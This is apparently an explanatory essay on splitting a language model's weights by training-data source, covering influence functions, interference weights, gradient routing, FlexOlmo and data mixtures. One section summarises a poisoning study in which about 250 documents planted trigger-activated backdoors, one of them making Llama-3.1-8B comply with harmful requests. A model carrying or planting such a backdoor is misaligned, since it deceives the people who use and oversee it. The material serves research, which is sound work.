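In the attention layers, most subcomponents had sizeable weights in several heads. One subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Together with one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", it detects phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The interaction is strongest in one head but also occurs in a second, so an analyst who studied either head alone would see only part of the mechanism. This supports the post's author's view of heads and Bushnaq's view that a better representation is possible.

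Even a simple prediction can involve many subcomponents. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". When the researchers searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, 150 remained. Skipping the search for damaging combinations gave much smaller sets, but these often gave the right word a probability of nearly 1, far higher than the real model did, so a small circuit can look convincing and still misdescribe how the network works.

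As a proof of concept, the researchers also used the subcomponents to rewrite by hand the part of the model's algorithm that predicts emoticons. Subtracting a branch is meant to allow a similar kind of edit, but it starts from a source of training data instead of a function.

### How this differs from a split by branch

Parameter decomposition groups weights by mechanism instead of by source. It also divides the final weights, including whatever remains of their random starting values, while the target equation begins with the starting weights and breaks down only what training changed. Parameter decomposition needs no training record, so it can be used on a network whose developer never released the data. It has no separate interaction terms for the weights, because interactions between mechanisms happen when the network runs.

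Knowing where a mechanism is used doesn't establish where it came from. Fungus text probably relies on the subcomponents that detect "there is", since field guides often use the phrase. But if fungus text makes up 2% of the data, the network could have learned to detect the phrase almost entirely from other text. Listing the subcomponents that are active on fungus text would show how the network processes that text, but not which part of the weights came from training on it.

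Local loss landscape decomposition, a method from 2025, comes closer to the data. It looks for directions in weight space, only a few of which are needed to reproduce the loss gradient of any one example. This resembles the original post's idea of clustering examples by their gradients, except that an example can use several directions at once, while simple clustering puts it in a single group. The directions still describe which weight changes would matter for each example now. To find out what a branch did during training, an analyst would have to record its updates or estimate its influence.

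Local loss landscape decomposition could also divide a change in the weights instead of the weights themselves. Someone on LessWrong has suggested applying it, or a sparse autoencoder, to the updates from reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a language model's weights. If it mostly strengthens or weakens existing circuits, a few directions might be enough to describe the change. For a developer who wants to know what one stage of training did, this may be easier than splitting pretraining by subject.

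### Tracing a mechanism back to its training data

Influence functions can connect the two kinds of split by estimating how removing a branch would change what a component does, such as how strongly an attention head copies from earlier repetitions. Repeating the calculation for every component and every branch would produce a table of each branch's estimated effect on each component.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a 2026 paper, uses influence functions to trace attention heads in the Pythia language models to particular training examples. The researchers checked the results by changing the data and retraining. Removing or adding a small fraction of the high-influence examples changed how induction heads and other recognisable heads emerged, while doing the same with random examples did not. When induction heads changed, the model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt also changed.

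This is better evidence than a list of high-scoring texts, because the interventions could have failed. It also complicates the idea that each branch has its own place in the network. Highly repetitive material, such as LaTeX (a typesetting language) and XML (a markup language), promoted induction heads, but the network also uses those heads on repeated names in novels. A mechanism can therefore be localised and traceable even when the branch that helped build it is not stored separately from the others.

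The table would also have the limits of influence functions. For example, if either of two branches alone could have taught the network to copy repetitions, both might score low.

### Skills that don't come apart cleanly

In 2025 Eric Michaud, whose clustering of gradients had come up in the LessWrong discussion, tested localisation by pruning. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, he and two colleagues asked whether developers could make a small, specialised network by cutting a large general one down to the components that a chosen skill needs. They found that skills were often not perfectly localised in components that could be kept or removed, so pruning damaged the chosen skill or left unwanted ones in place.

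Pruning could still do better than training a small network to imitate the large one. Michaud and colleagues also tried adding a penalty during further training, to move the wanted skill into fewer components while the network forgot its other skills. How widely a skill is spread therefore depends partly on how the network was trained. Developers can reduce the spread, but they are then explaining an altered network.

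Their experiments with artificial tasks point to a problem that no choice of representation would solve. Some narrow skills depended on simpler ones, and a network learned the narrow skills far more easily when its training data covered the simpler ones too. Suppose a network needs ordinary arithmetic before it can learn to calculate fungicide doses. Most of the dosing skill would then appear in the interaction term of the target equation, even if one small set of weights ended up carrying it.

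### Large weights that do very little

Research on interference weights gives reasons to be careful when interpreting the largest entries of a fungi part, which is where an analyst would naturally look next if they obtained one. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A connection the network needs then creates others it does not need, because they share the same numbers.

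*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied these unwanted connections in small artificial networks, where the researchers knew which circuit the network was supposed to learn. A weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit. Anthropic's follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), looked for the same thing in a one-layer network with 2.9 million weights, trained on real text.

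The researchers studied virtual weights, which come from multiplying the network's matrices together. One example is the direct effect of the current token on the score of one possible next token. The network has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million such effects. All of them pass through a vector of 256 numbers, and the two matrices that produce them have only 2.1 million entries together. Training can't set 16.8 million effects independently with 2.1 million numbers, so some of the effects are by-products.

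One example came from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the network should predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct effect of "IN" was to raise the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the network counteracted this effect so strongly that it hardly influenced the prediction. When it did, it made the prediction worse.

To separate size from effect, the researchers defined a virtual weight's effectiveness as

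½ × average over texts of Var_p(a)

where a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and Var_p is the variance of those contributions under the network's predicted probabilities. Suppose that a connection adds 1 to the score of a token whose probability is 50%. Its effectiveness is 0.125. A connection three times as large, to a token whose probability is 0.01%, has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. The larger connection matters nearly 300 times less, because its target was never a serious candidate.

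They also measured helpfulness, the average rise in the loss from removing a virtual weight. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Sorting by effectiveness separated them much better than sorting by size, and the most effective weights were consistently helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same fraction of the smallest weights raised the loss considerably more.

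Cutting away interference still left a large circuit diagram. Writing out all the connections had turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million, and roughly half of a random sample were helpful on average. The researchers estimated that 90% of the total helpfulness came from 2.43% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is still more than the original number of weights. They suspect that a better set of features would give a sparser description.

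These results are about virtual weights, and removing one does not correspond to any edit of the original matrices, but the warning probably applies to branches too. A fungi part could be long because fungus text pushed many weights in directions that barely affect the output, or it could be short but essential. To rank the branches, an analyst should remove each part and measure how the predictions change.

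The "utions" example raises another problem for the proposal. The network did not learn from any text that "utions" follows "IN", so no branch contains the fact that this connection seems to express. A sum of updates would still divide the connection among the branches, according to how their texts changed the matrices it comes from. The division would be arithmetically correct, but it would mislead a reader who took each part as a summary of what the network learned from that branch.

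### Training a network to keep branches apart

A developer who wants separate traces can try to create them during training. The simplest way is to give each branch its own copy of every weight and add the copies when the network runs. Each training example changes only its own branch's copy. In the one-weight network, w is the sum of three copies, which at T = 10 are 0.09 for animals, 1.61 for plants and −0.60 for fungi. These are exactly the sums of each branch's updates, and the network now stores them.

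Even when a branch's trace is perfectly confined in this way, deleting its copy does not undo the branch's effect on training. Deleting the fungi copy changes the weight from 1.10 to 1.70, whereas retraining without fungus text gives 1.163. The animal and plant copies grew while the fungi copy was lowering the weight, so they compensate for it. With twice as much training, the deletion leaves 2.32, which is worse.

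Switching off the fungi copy whenever the network trains on other text removes the adjustment. The animal and plant copies then reach a total of 1.163 on their own. The fungi copy is switched on for fungus text and settles at −3.163, which brings the total to −2, the best value for that text. Deleting the fungi copy now gives exactly the retrained weight. The drawback is that this requires a way to determine when the copy should be on. If it stayed on for everything, the network would treat all text as fungus text.

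*Gradient Routing*, by Cloud and colleagues in 2024, introduced a practical method for confining what a network learns. The developer multiplies the gradients by masks that depend on the training example:

change in the weights = −α × (sum of M(b) ⊙ G(b) over all branches b)

where M(b) contains a number for each weight, usually 0 or 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If M(fungi) is 1 for one block of neurons and 0 elsewhere, fungus text can change only that block. The developer can later delete the block, and usually trains the rest of the network a little more to repair the damage.

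In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and confined what it learned from stories about forests to a chosen region of the model. Deleting that region made the model much worse at forest stories and somewhat worse at the others. The method also worked when only some of the relevant texts had labels. They call this absorption. Once a region handles a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject tend to use it too, so their gradients strengthen what the region has already learned.

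Absorption is useful because labels are never complete. A classifier might file a novel that describes a mushroom poisoning under fiction. Without absorption, everything the network learned about mushrooms from that novel would go into the shared weights. But with absorption, the fungi region also stores fungus knowledge that came from novels, so it no longer records only what the fungus branch contributed.

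*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, December 2025) presented a variant called selective gradient masking. Text on the target subject updates only the weights set aside for it. Labelled text on other subjects trains the network with those weights switched off, as in the second version of the one-weight example, and unlabelled text trains the whole network. The researchers tested the method by removing one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia.

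When some labels were wrong, selective gradient masking gave a better trade-off between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest than either leaving out the labelled text or using the earlier form of gradient routing. Some target knowledge still leaked into the shared weights, but the removal was fairly durable. To restore the model's original performance on the removed subject, an attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps as with RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training. This suggests that selective gradient masking removed most of the knowledge rather than just suppressing it.

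Biology is a hard case for the proposal because it overlaps with many other subjects, and the developer sets the boundary by choosing the labels. A model that loses its biology weights may also get worse at chemistry and medicine, and nobody can say in advance how much of this decline comes from leakage and how much from losing biology that those subjects need.

*FlexOlmo*, released in 2025 by a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, separates whole datasets. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router chooses which blocks of weights, called experts, process each token. Each data owner trains an expert on private data alongside a frozen copy of an expert trained on public data. The frozen copy gives the experts a common reference, so they can be trained in different places and still work together without pooling the data. An owner who later withdraws can have their expert removed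 without retraining.

The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the independently trained experts to the public model improved its performance by a relative 41% on average, and the combined model did 10.1% better than earlier ways of merging models. It also outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of compute. At least in this setting, keeping the sources apart did not reduce performance.

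FlexOlmo comes closest to being a large language model whose weights can be sorted by data source, but the split is incomplete. Every private expert builds on the public expert, which holds what the network learned from general text, including text about the private experts' subjects. Removing the news expert removes what one news archive contributed, but the network keeps everything it learned about current affairs from the public data. The experts also still interact, because the router combines the outputs of several experts and later layers process the result.

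All of these methods also require the developer to choose the branches before training. They can make a future network easier to split, but they cannot recover the parts of a network already trained on everything at once.

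## When one branch dominates the data

The LessWrong author expected training data to lean heavily towards animals, and within animals towards humans. Giving every branch its own weights during training would not solve this problem, because it would produce one enormous block of weights and several tiny ones. The skew depends on both the data and the choice of branches.

### What the training data contains

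*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the composition of Dolma 3 Mix, the text the Allen Institute for AI used to pretrain its open language model Olmo 3. The developers collected 9.31 trillion tokens, then left out some of the text and repeated some of the rest to make a mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens.

| Source | Tokens collected | Tokens in the mixture | Share of the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
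| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Web pages supply three quarters of the text, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply about one token in 2,400. The text is even more skewed by language, because the developers kept only English web pages and PDFs. A split by language would therefore put nearly all the prose in one branch.

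"Web pages" describes where text came from, not what it is about. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. The topics are fairly even in size. The largest are entertainment (8.1%), politics (7.9%) and finance and business (7.5%), and the smallest are industry (1.7%) and adult content (1.1%). Formats vary more, from personal blogs (22.9%) and product pages (11.5%) down to lists of frequently asked questions (0.4%).

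The topics are similar in size partly because Wettig and colleagues merged rare subjects into larger groups to give every category a reasonable presence. Mining and agriculture, for example, both count as industry. The same web text can therefore look balanced or badly skewed, depending on how we define the categories.

None of the 24 topics is devoted to plants, animals or fungi. A field guide to mushrooms would probably count as science and technology (4.1%), and a mushroom recipe as food and dining (3.6%). Most of the other topics, such as politics, sport, religion and fashion, are about what people do. The list of topics supports the author's guess about humans but doesn't give a figure for the animal branch.

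An analyst who wants a dataset that follows the tree of life has to turn to images. *TreeOfLife 200M* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 233 million images, of which 49.3% show animals, 45.9% plants and 3.9% fungi. Animals and plants are much more evenly balanced than the author expected for text, partly because of who took the pictures. *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier version of the collection, explains that most of the images come from members of the public, who favour plants and charismatic species. The researchers also removed images with human faces, so humans, the branch the author expected to dominate, are almost missing.

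Even if the first three branches are all fairly large, dividing them a few times produces extreme imbalance. Flowering plants, insects, birds, mushrooms and mammals each have millions of images, while some groups of microscopic organisms have a dozen or fewer.

### Why estimates fail for a large branch

In the one-weight network, the influence function was ten times too small for animal text, which made up 90% of the data. The size of this error depends on the branch's share of the data.

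Let p be the branch's share, a its preferred weight, and r the weight that the rest of the data would produce alone. Training on everything gives

w = pa + (1 − p)r

Retraining without the branch gives r, so

removal effect = r − w = p(r − a)

The influence function instead gives

estimate = p(w − a) = p(1 − p)(r − a)

and therefore

removal effect = estimate / (1 − p)

The estimate is too small by a factor of 10 for animals, 1.09 for plants and 1.02 for fungi. Applied to the real datasets, the same formula gives these factors:

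| Branch | Share | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages in Dolma 3 Mix | 76.1% | 4.18 |
| Academic PDFs in Dolma 3 Mix | 13.6% | 1.16 |
| Code in Dolma 3 Mix | 6.89% | 1.07 |
| Personal blogs among web pages | 22.9% | 1.30 |
| Entertainment among web pages | 8.1% | 1.09 |
| Animals in TreeOfLife-200M | 49.3% | 1.97 |
| Fungi in TreeOfLife-200M | 3.9% | 1.04 |

These factors would be right for a real network only if it behaved like the one-weight network, but they indicate where to expect trouble.

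The estimate also makes a dominant branch look unimportant. For a fixed distance between a and r, p(1 − p) is largest when the branch is half the data and falls towards zero as the branch's share approaches 100%. The influence function gives +0.09 for removing the animal text and −0.09 for removing everything else, while the true effects are +0.90 and −0.10. A 90% branch and a 10% branch get estimates of the same size because a small shift towards one is an equally small shift away from the other.

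Dividing every estimate by (1 − p) works in the one-weight network because every branch's loss has the same curvature. In general, the correction depends on the branch's share of the total curvature rather than its share of the data. If the loss on fungus text curved 30 times as sharply as the others, fungus text would supply 38% of the total curvature while making up only 2% of the data, and its estimate would be too small by a factor of 1.61. When each branch has its own weight, a branch supplies all the curvature for that weight, however little text it has, and the formula divides zero by zero.

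A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, so a single correction factor isn't enough. Calculating the curvature from the remaining data instead of all the data gives the right answer if the loss is exactly quadratic. But in a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move, and removing the dominant branch moves them a long way.

The mixture formula from the work on susceptibilities shows how far a local estimate must be extrapolated to predict the effect of removing a branch. In the formula, h is the amount by which the data shifts towards a branch, and removing a branch that makes up a fraction p of the data corresponds to h = −p/(1 − p). This is −0.02 for fungi and −0.09 for plants, but −9 for animals. Extrapolating to −9 is harmless in the one-weight network because its response happens to be a straight line, but there is no reason to expect this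 in a real network. Influence functions, susceptibilities and slopes through the training run are all local estimates, so for a branch as large as the web pages in Dolma 3 Mix, the analyst has to retrain.

### Small branches with large effects

A small branch can still have a large effect. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Feldman and Zhang, estimated how much individual training images affected image classifiers' accuracy on particular test images. The networks memorised outliers and wrongly labelled images, but also examples that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Feldman and Zhang argued that this matters when data has a long tail of rare cases, and that limiting memorisation would therefore harm under-represented groups more. Removing the only picture of a rare variety may make the network fail on it, whereas removing one of thousands of similar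 pictures changes little.

The effect of a branch's share of the data can also have a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) made up biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text, trained language models on the mixture, and tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

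Researchers trained a model with 410 million weights on 32 billion tokens of text that included 1.28 million biographies. The model recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the text, but got about 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even when the run was extended to 512 billion tokens and each biography had appeared about 200 times. A model with 70 million weights, trained on fewer biographies, did no better after each had appeared about 3,000 times. The jump also appeared in the loss, so it is not just a result of marking answers as right or wrong.

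Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain this by the network's limited capacity. Let s be the share of biographies in the text, and f the frequency of one fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about that fact lowers the average loss in proportion to sf. Using the same capacity for web text lowers it by (1 − s) times the slope of the web-text loss. A network that minimises the total loss learns the fact only if

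sf > (1 − s) × (fall in web-text loss per extra bit of capacity)

The biographical facts all have the same frequency, so they become worth learning at about the same point. A larger network has already learned the most valuable patterns in web text, so an extra bit of capacity used on web text gains less, and facts become worth learning at a lower frequency. In the experiments, the frequency a fact needed fell in proportion to 1/M^1.15, where M is the size of the model. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare.

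This is a serious problem for local estimates. Judging by the slope at a 30% share, a little more biography text would not improve recall, yet raising the share to 40% produced most of the gain. The weights are misleading too. Biography text supplied 30% of the average gradient at that share, so the sum of its updates may have been large, even though the model could recall hardly any of the facts. It presumably learned how the sentences were worded. A small model might also learn no facts from a branch from which a large model learns most of them.

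Because of the threshold, deleting data can be useful. Gu, Lyu and colleagues kept only half of the biographies in the training data of a 410-million-weight model and repeated them more often. This raised accuracy across the original set from near zero to 37.46%. Keeping 56.25% gave 39.81%, but keeping 62.5% brought accuracy back to near zero because each biography again appeared too rarely. In another experiment, they added short lines containing only a name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies. When the added lines came to 30% of the original biographies' length, the model learned 20 times as many facts, although the total share of biographical text in the training data had not changed.

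Real branches will probably show smoother changes. As Gu, Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, Wikipedia mixes simple facts with scientific theories, and these may have different thresholds. But even if the curve for the whole branch is smooth, the model may still learn each fact suddenly. Wikipedia's tiny share of Dolma 3 Mix also doesn't mean that Olmo 3 learned none of its facts, since many of them appear elsewhere on the web.

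For some behaviours, the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* using a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. They built each poisoned document from a piece of ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

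Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Adding clean text did not weaken the effect, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

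Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The German backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text, so the timing of the poisoned documents matters as well as their number.

These results seem to conflict with the biography experiments, where share of the data was decisive and repetition didn't help. The difference is probably in what the network has to store. A backdoor is a single rule that improves the prediction of hundreds of tokens in every poisoned document, so it is worth storing even if it is very rare. The biographies contain millions of separate facts, each of which helps predict only a few tokens. The models may have failed to learn the backdoor from 100 documents because they had too few training steps, rather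 than because of limited capacity.

The two results also conflict less across model sizes than they first appear to. Souly and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size, so if the required frequency falls as 1/M^1.15, the required number of documents falls only as 1/M^0.15. That is a drop of about a third between 600 million and 13 billion weights, which a test with 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss.

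A split of the weights would have trouble with the poisoned documents, even though the formula for the one-weight network predicts a negligible error for so small a branch. Hardly any other text contains the trigger, so these documents presumably supply almost all the curvature in the directions that control the network's response to it. An influence function could therefore badly underestimate the effect of removing them.

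### Splitting the dominant branch

An obvious remedy is to divide the large branch until no piece dominates. *Olmo 3* does something similar to control its data mixture, sorting web pages into the same 24 topics and then dividing each topic into 20 levels of quality, which gives 480 groups. Wettig and colleagues point out that their labelling method could also build further levels inside each topic.

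Suppose an analyst divides the animal text in the one-weight network into nine branches, each with a share of 10% and a preferred weight of 1. The influence function's estimate for removing any one branch is now quite accurate, at 0.0100 compared with a true effect of 0.0111. But the nine true effects total only 0.10, while removing all the animal text raises the weight by 0.90. Removing one branch has little effect because the other eight keep the weight near 1.

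After the split, each new branch's measured effect is therefore what text about, say, mammals contributes while all the other animal text stays, rather than what animal text contributes as a whole. The missing effect is now in the interactions between the new branches. The number of interactions to measure also rises from four with the original three branches to 2,036 with eleven.

Splitting a branch is more informative when its pieces differ. If a weight of 0 were best for half of the animal text and a weight of 2 were best for the other half, a weight of 1 would still be best for the whole branch. The estimates would be +0.495 for the first half and −0.405 for the second. They add up to only 0.09, so a single estimate for the whole branch would not show that the halves conflict.

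Dividing text by both topic and format can prevent any one group from dominating the data, but it can also leave many groups so small that labelling errors matter. Topic and format are almost independent in the web text that Wettig and colleagues labelled, so combining them gives 576 distinct groups. If they were fully independent, blogs about entertainment would make up 1.9% of the text, more than 400 times the share of lists of questions about adult content (0.004%).

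Those errors are fairly common. The researchers trained a small classifier to imitate a much larger language model's topic labels. On pages where the larger model was confident, the classifier agreed with it 93.5% of the time on average, but only 87.1% of the time for the hardest topic. Even a low error rate can spoil a small branch if the mislabelled text comes from a large one. If a classifier labelled 1% of the animal text in the one-weight network as fungus text, nearly a third of the "fungus" branch would be about animals.

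### Reporting effects per token

An analyst can also divide each branch's effect by its share of the data, so that large branches no longer look important just because they are large. In the one-weight network, the removal effects become 1.00 for animals, −2.07 for plants and 3.16 for fungi, so fungus text goes from having the smallest effect to having the largest.

This ranking shows which kind of text has the most effect for its length, which is useful to someone deciding what text to buy. It doesn't explain the trained network, because animal text holds the weight near 1 by being so plentiful, and dividing by its share of the data removes the effect of quantity. A complete account should give each branch's effect both before and after dividing by its share.

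The per-token figure is also an average, which can be very different from the effect of the next token. In the biography experiment, the first 30% of the mixture barely improved recall and the next 10% improved it a great deal, so the average at 40% is too high for the first part and too low for the second. Similarly, the first 100 poisoned documents had no visible effect on their own, but that doesn't mean an attacker could leave them out of a set of 250.

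An effect per token is ambiguous when the training data repeats documents, because the analyst can count each token once or every time the model reads it. Dolma 3 Mix contains about three times as many tokens of code as the developers collected, and about 4.5 times as many tokens of mathematical web pages, because it repeats documents. The effect per token of mathematics is therefore about 4.5 times as large if the analyst counts each token once. A publisher asking what its archive is worth would probably want that figure, while a developer with a fixed training budget would want the effect per token read.

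### Training on rebalanced data

Developers can avoid the skew by training a new model on data split more evenly among the branches. In the one-weight network, equal shares would make the weight 0.67 instead of 1.10. Every branch's influence estimate would then be too small by the same factor, 1.5, so the estimates would at least rank the branches correctly.

But the branches also have different effects in the new network. Removing animal text now lowers the weight by 0.17, whereas it raised the original weight by 0.90. Removing fungus text raises it by 1.33, compared with 0.063 before. A rebalanced model shows what each branch would do if the data were even. This may be the fairer comparison between subjects, but it does not explain the model that people use.

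The amount of real data available also limits rebalancing. Raising fungus text from 2% to a third of the same total would mean using each text about 17 times. The Olmo 3 developers avoided repeating any category more than about four to seven times, because the model learns less from each further copy. Even seven copies of everything they had from Wikipedia and Wikibooks would make up only 0.4% of the mixture.

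Within such limits, moderate rebalancing can improve a model. To choose their mixture, the Olmo 3 developers trained many small models on different proportions and fitted formulas much like data mixing laws to the results. The chosen web mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software than the natural one. They then compared billion-weight models trained on the two mixtures. The new mixture lowered the loss on benchmark answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte of text, and by up to 0.209. The loss rose on 13 of the 54 tasks, by no more than 0.035. As in the experiments that removed code or mathematics, the comparison can't separate the effect of adding some text from that of removing other text.

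There is also no neutral balance, so anyone who rebalances the data must first decide what the model is for. Wettig and colleagues searched for the best topic mixture for two benchmarks. For MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, the search raised science and technology from 4.1% to 26.3% of the data and cut home and hobbies from 5.9% to 1.1%. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it cut science and technology to 2.3% and raised home and hobbies to 16.5%. Equal shares would suit neither benchmark particularly well.

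## Narrow use and the choice of branches

A developer who rebalances the data has to decide what the model is for. The second obstacle in the LessWrong comment, the narrow range of real use, raises the same question. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed figures on use since the comment appeared.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages by topic, without any person reading them. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports OpenAI's newest figures, which were produced with the same classifier prompts. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies what each conversation with its model Claude produced. The table compares the leading categories with the largest topics Wettig and colleagues found in web text.

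| Rank | ChatGPT messages, September 2026 | Claude conversations, 2026 | Web text by topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Practical guidance, 28.1% | Explanations, 17% | Entertainment, 8.1% |
| 2 | Writing, 21.4% | Documents and reports, 15% | Politics, 7.9% |
| 3 | Seeking information, 20.2% | Guidance, 11% | Finance and business, 7.5% |

The last column lists subjects, while the other two list kinds of help. In about two thirds of the writing requests that Chatterji and colleagues counted, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they had supplied. If someone asks for a shorter version of an email about a football match, the subject is sport, but the task mainly requires the ability to shorten emails. Most categories of use therefore have no matching branch, which is a worse mismatch than a difference in percentages.

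Programming is an exception because code is both a kind of text and a kind of task. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, and code made up 6.89% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. But programming's share of use depends heavily on the product. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and notes that its figures therefore probably understate technical use.

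The languages in the training data can also differ from the ones users write in. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. A model trained on Olmo 3's almost entirely English prose would work poorly for these users.

Whether use looks narrow depends on how finely we divide it. The three largest ChatGPT categories cover 70% of messages, while the ten most common work tasks in Anthropic's more detailed list made up only 19% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. The comment was right about the mismatch, but use is broader than it suggests and seems to be getting broader.

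All these shares are rough estimates. Chatterji and colleagues put information seeking at 24% of ChatGPT use in mid-2025, while OpenAI's newer series puts it at 18.3% for June 2025. Search Engine Journal found nothing in OpenAI's documentation that explains the difference.

### Weighting a part by its effect on queries

A branch's part matters to users only through its effect on the queries they send. Let u be the gradient of the average loss on a sample of real queries, calculated at the trained weights. To first order, a part contributes

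part(b) · u

to that loss. A negative number means that the part lowers the loss. Subtracting the part from the network should change the loss by the same amount with the opposite sign.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the queries are all questions about spreadsheet formulas. The sports part is (4, 0) and the software part is (0, 0.5), so the trained weights are (4, 0.5) if training started from zero. The loss on the queries is ½(w₂ − 1)², which does not depend on the first weight. Its gradient is (0, −0.5), so the sports part scores 0 and the software part scores −0.25. The sports part is eight times as long as the software part, but deleting it would not change the loss on these queries.

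The score for the software part is only approximate. Deleting that part raises the loss from 0.125 to 0.5, which is a rise of 0.375 rather than the estimated 0.25. The approximation gets worse as the network gets better at the task. If the software part were (0, 1), the network would answer the queries perfectly and the slope would be zero. The part's score would then be zero, although deleting it would raise the loss by 0.5. An analyst can avoid this error by averaging the slope over the path from the full network to the network without the part, as Eichin and colleagues do for training steps. In the original example, the slope is −0.5 for the full network and −1 without the part, and the average of −0.75 gives exactly 0.375.

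The calculation also needs answers to the queries, because the loss measures how well the network predicts a particular text. These answers have to come from outside the network, such as from people or another model. The network's own answers don't work because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when one answer becomes more likely, others must become less likely. If we average over answers drawn from the network, the slopes of the loss cancel and u is zero. Alternatively, the analyst can replace the loss with a measure of a specific behaviour, such as how much more likely the network is to answer "safe" than "poisonous".

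Outside researchers rarely have access to real queries, but they can use WildChat, a public set of conversations with a third-party chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues released their classifications of 100,000 WildChat messages.

Once the parts exist, scoring them takes little compute. Scoring twenty branches on the seven broad topics that Chatterji and colleagues use would take 140 dot products. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, so the analyst can compute the scores for each topic once and weight them by whatever topic shares apply.

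These shares can change quickly. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May. Suppose that tax questions normally make up 0.5% of queries, and that the branch of text about tax law lowers the loss on them by 0.10 and has no effect on other questions. With no change in the weights, the branch then lowers the average loss by 0.0005 on a normal day and by 0.004 on April 14.

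To predict the result of retraining without the branch, the analyst has to take the dot product with the removal effect, or an estimate of it, instead of with a sum of updates. If the estimate comes from influence functions, the dot product is the sum of the ordinary influence scores of the branch's examples.

### Training stages as branches

A chatbot's answers also depend on training that has little to do with subjects. Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. In post-training, it learns to give good answers. Developers fine-tune the network on questions with ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which another model grades its answers or a program checks them against known solutions. During post-training, the network usually also learns to avoid responses that the developer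 considers harmful.

A pretrained network given "How do I descale a kettle?" might continue with more questions, as a web page could. Post-training makes the assistant answer the question instead. Even an exact split of the pretraining text into plants, animals and fungi has no term for the effect of post-training.

The training stages themselves can serve as branches:

final weights = starting weights + change in pretraining + change in fine-tuning + change in reinforcement learning

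A developer needs only the weights saved at the end of each stage, with no labeled text, and finds each part by subtracting one set of weights from the next. The sum is exact under any update rule, including Adam.

The last stage has the further advantage that subtracting its part gives exactly the network the developer would have had without that stage, because no training came after it. When the one-weight network trains on animals, then plants, then fungi, its weight goes from 0 to 1 to 3 to −2. The fungi part is −5, and subtracting it gives 3, the correct weight for training on animals and then plants. The plants part is 2, and subtracting it gives −4. But without the plants stage the weight would still end at −2, because training on fungi would take it there anyway. To learn what fine-tuning contributed when reinforcement learning came after it, a developer therefore has to repeat the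 reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

The stages also interact strongly. Without pretraining, the model would have almost no learned behavior for post-training to adjust. Pretraining text presumably contains many polite, helpful answers, and post-training makes the model produce that kind of text by default. As in the toy network with two weights in a row, it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the politeness comes from each stage, but a developer can still sensibly ask which data to change to make the model more or less polite.

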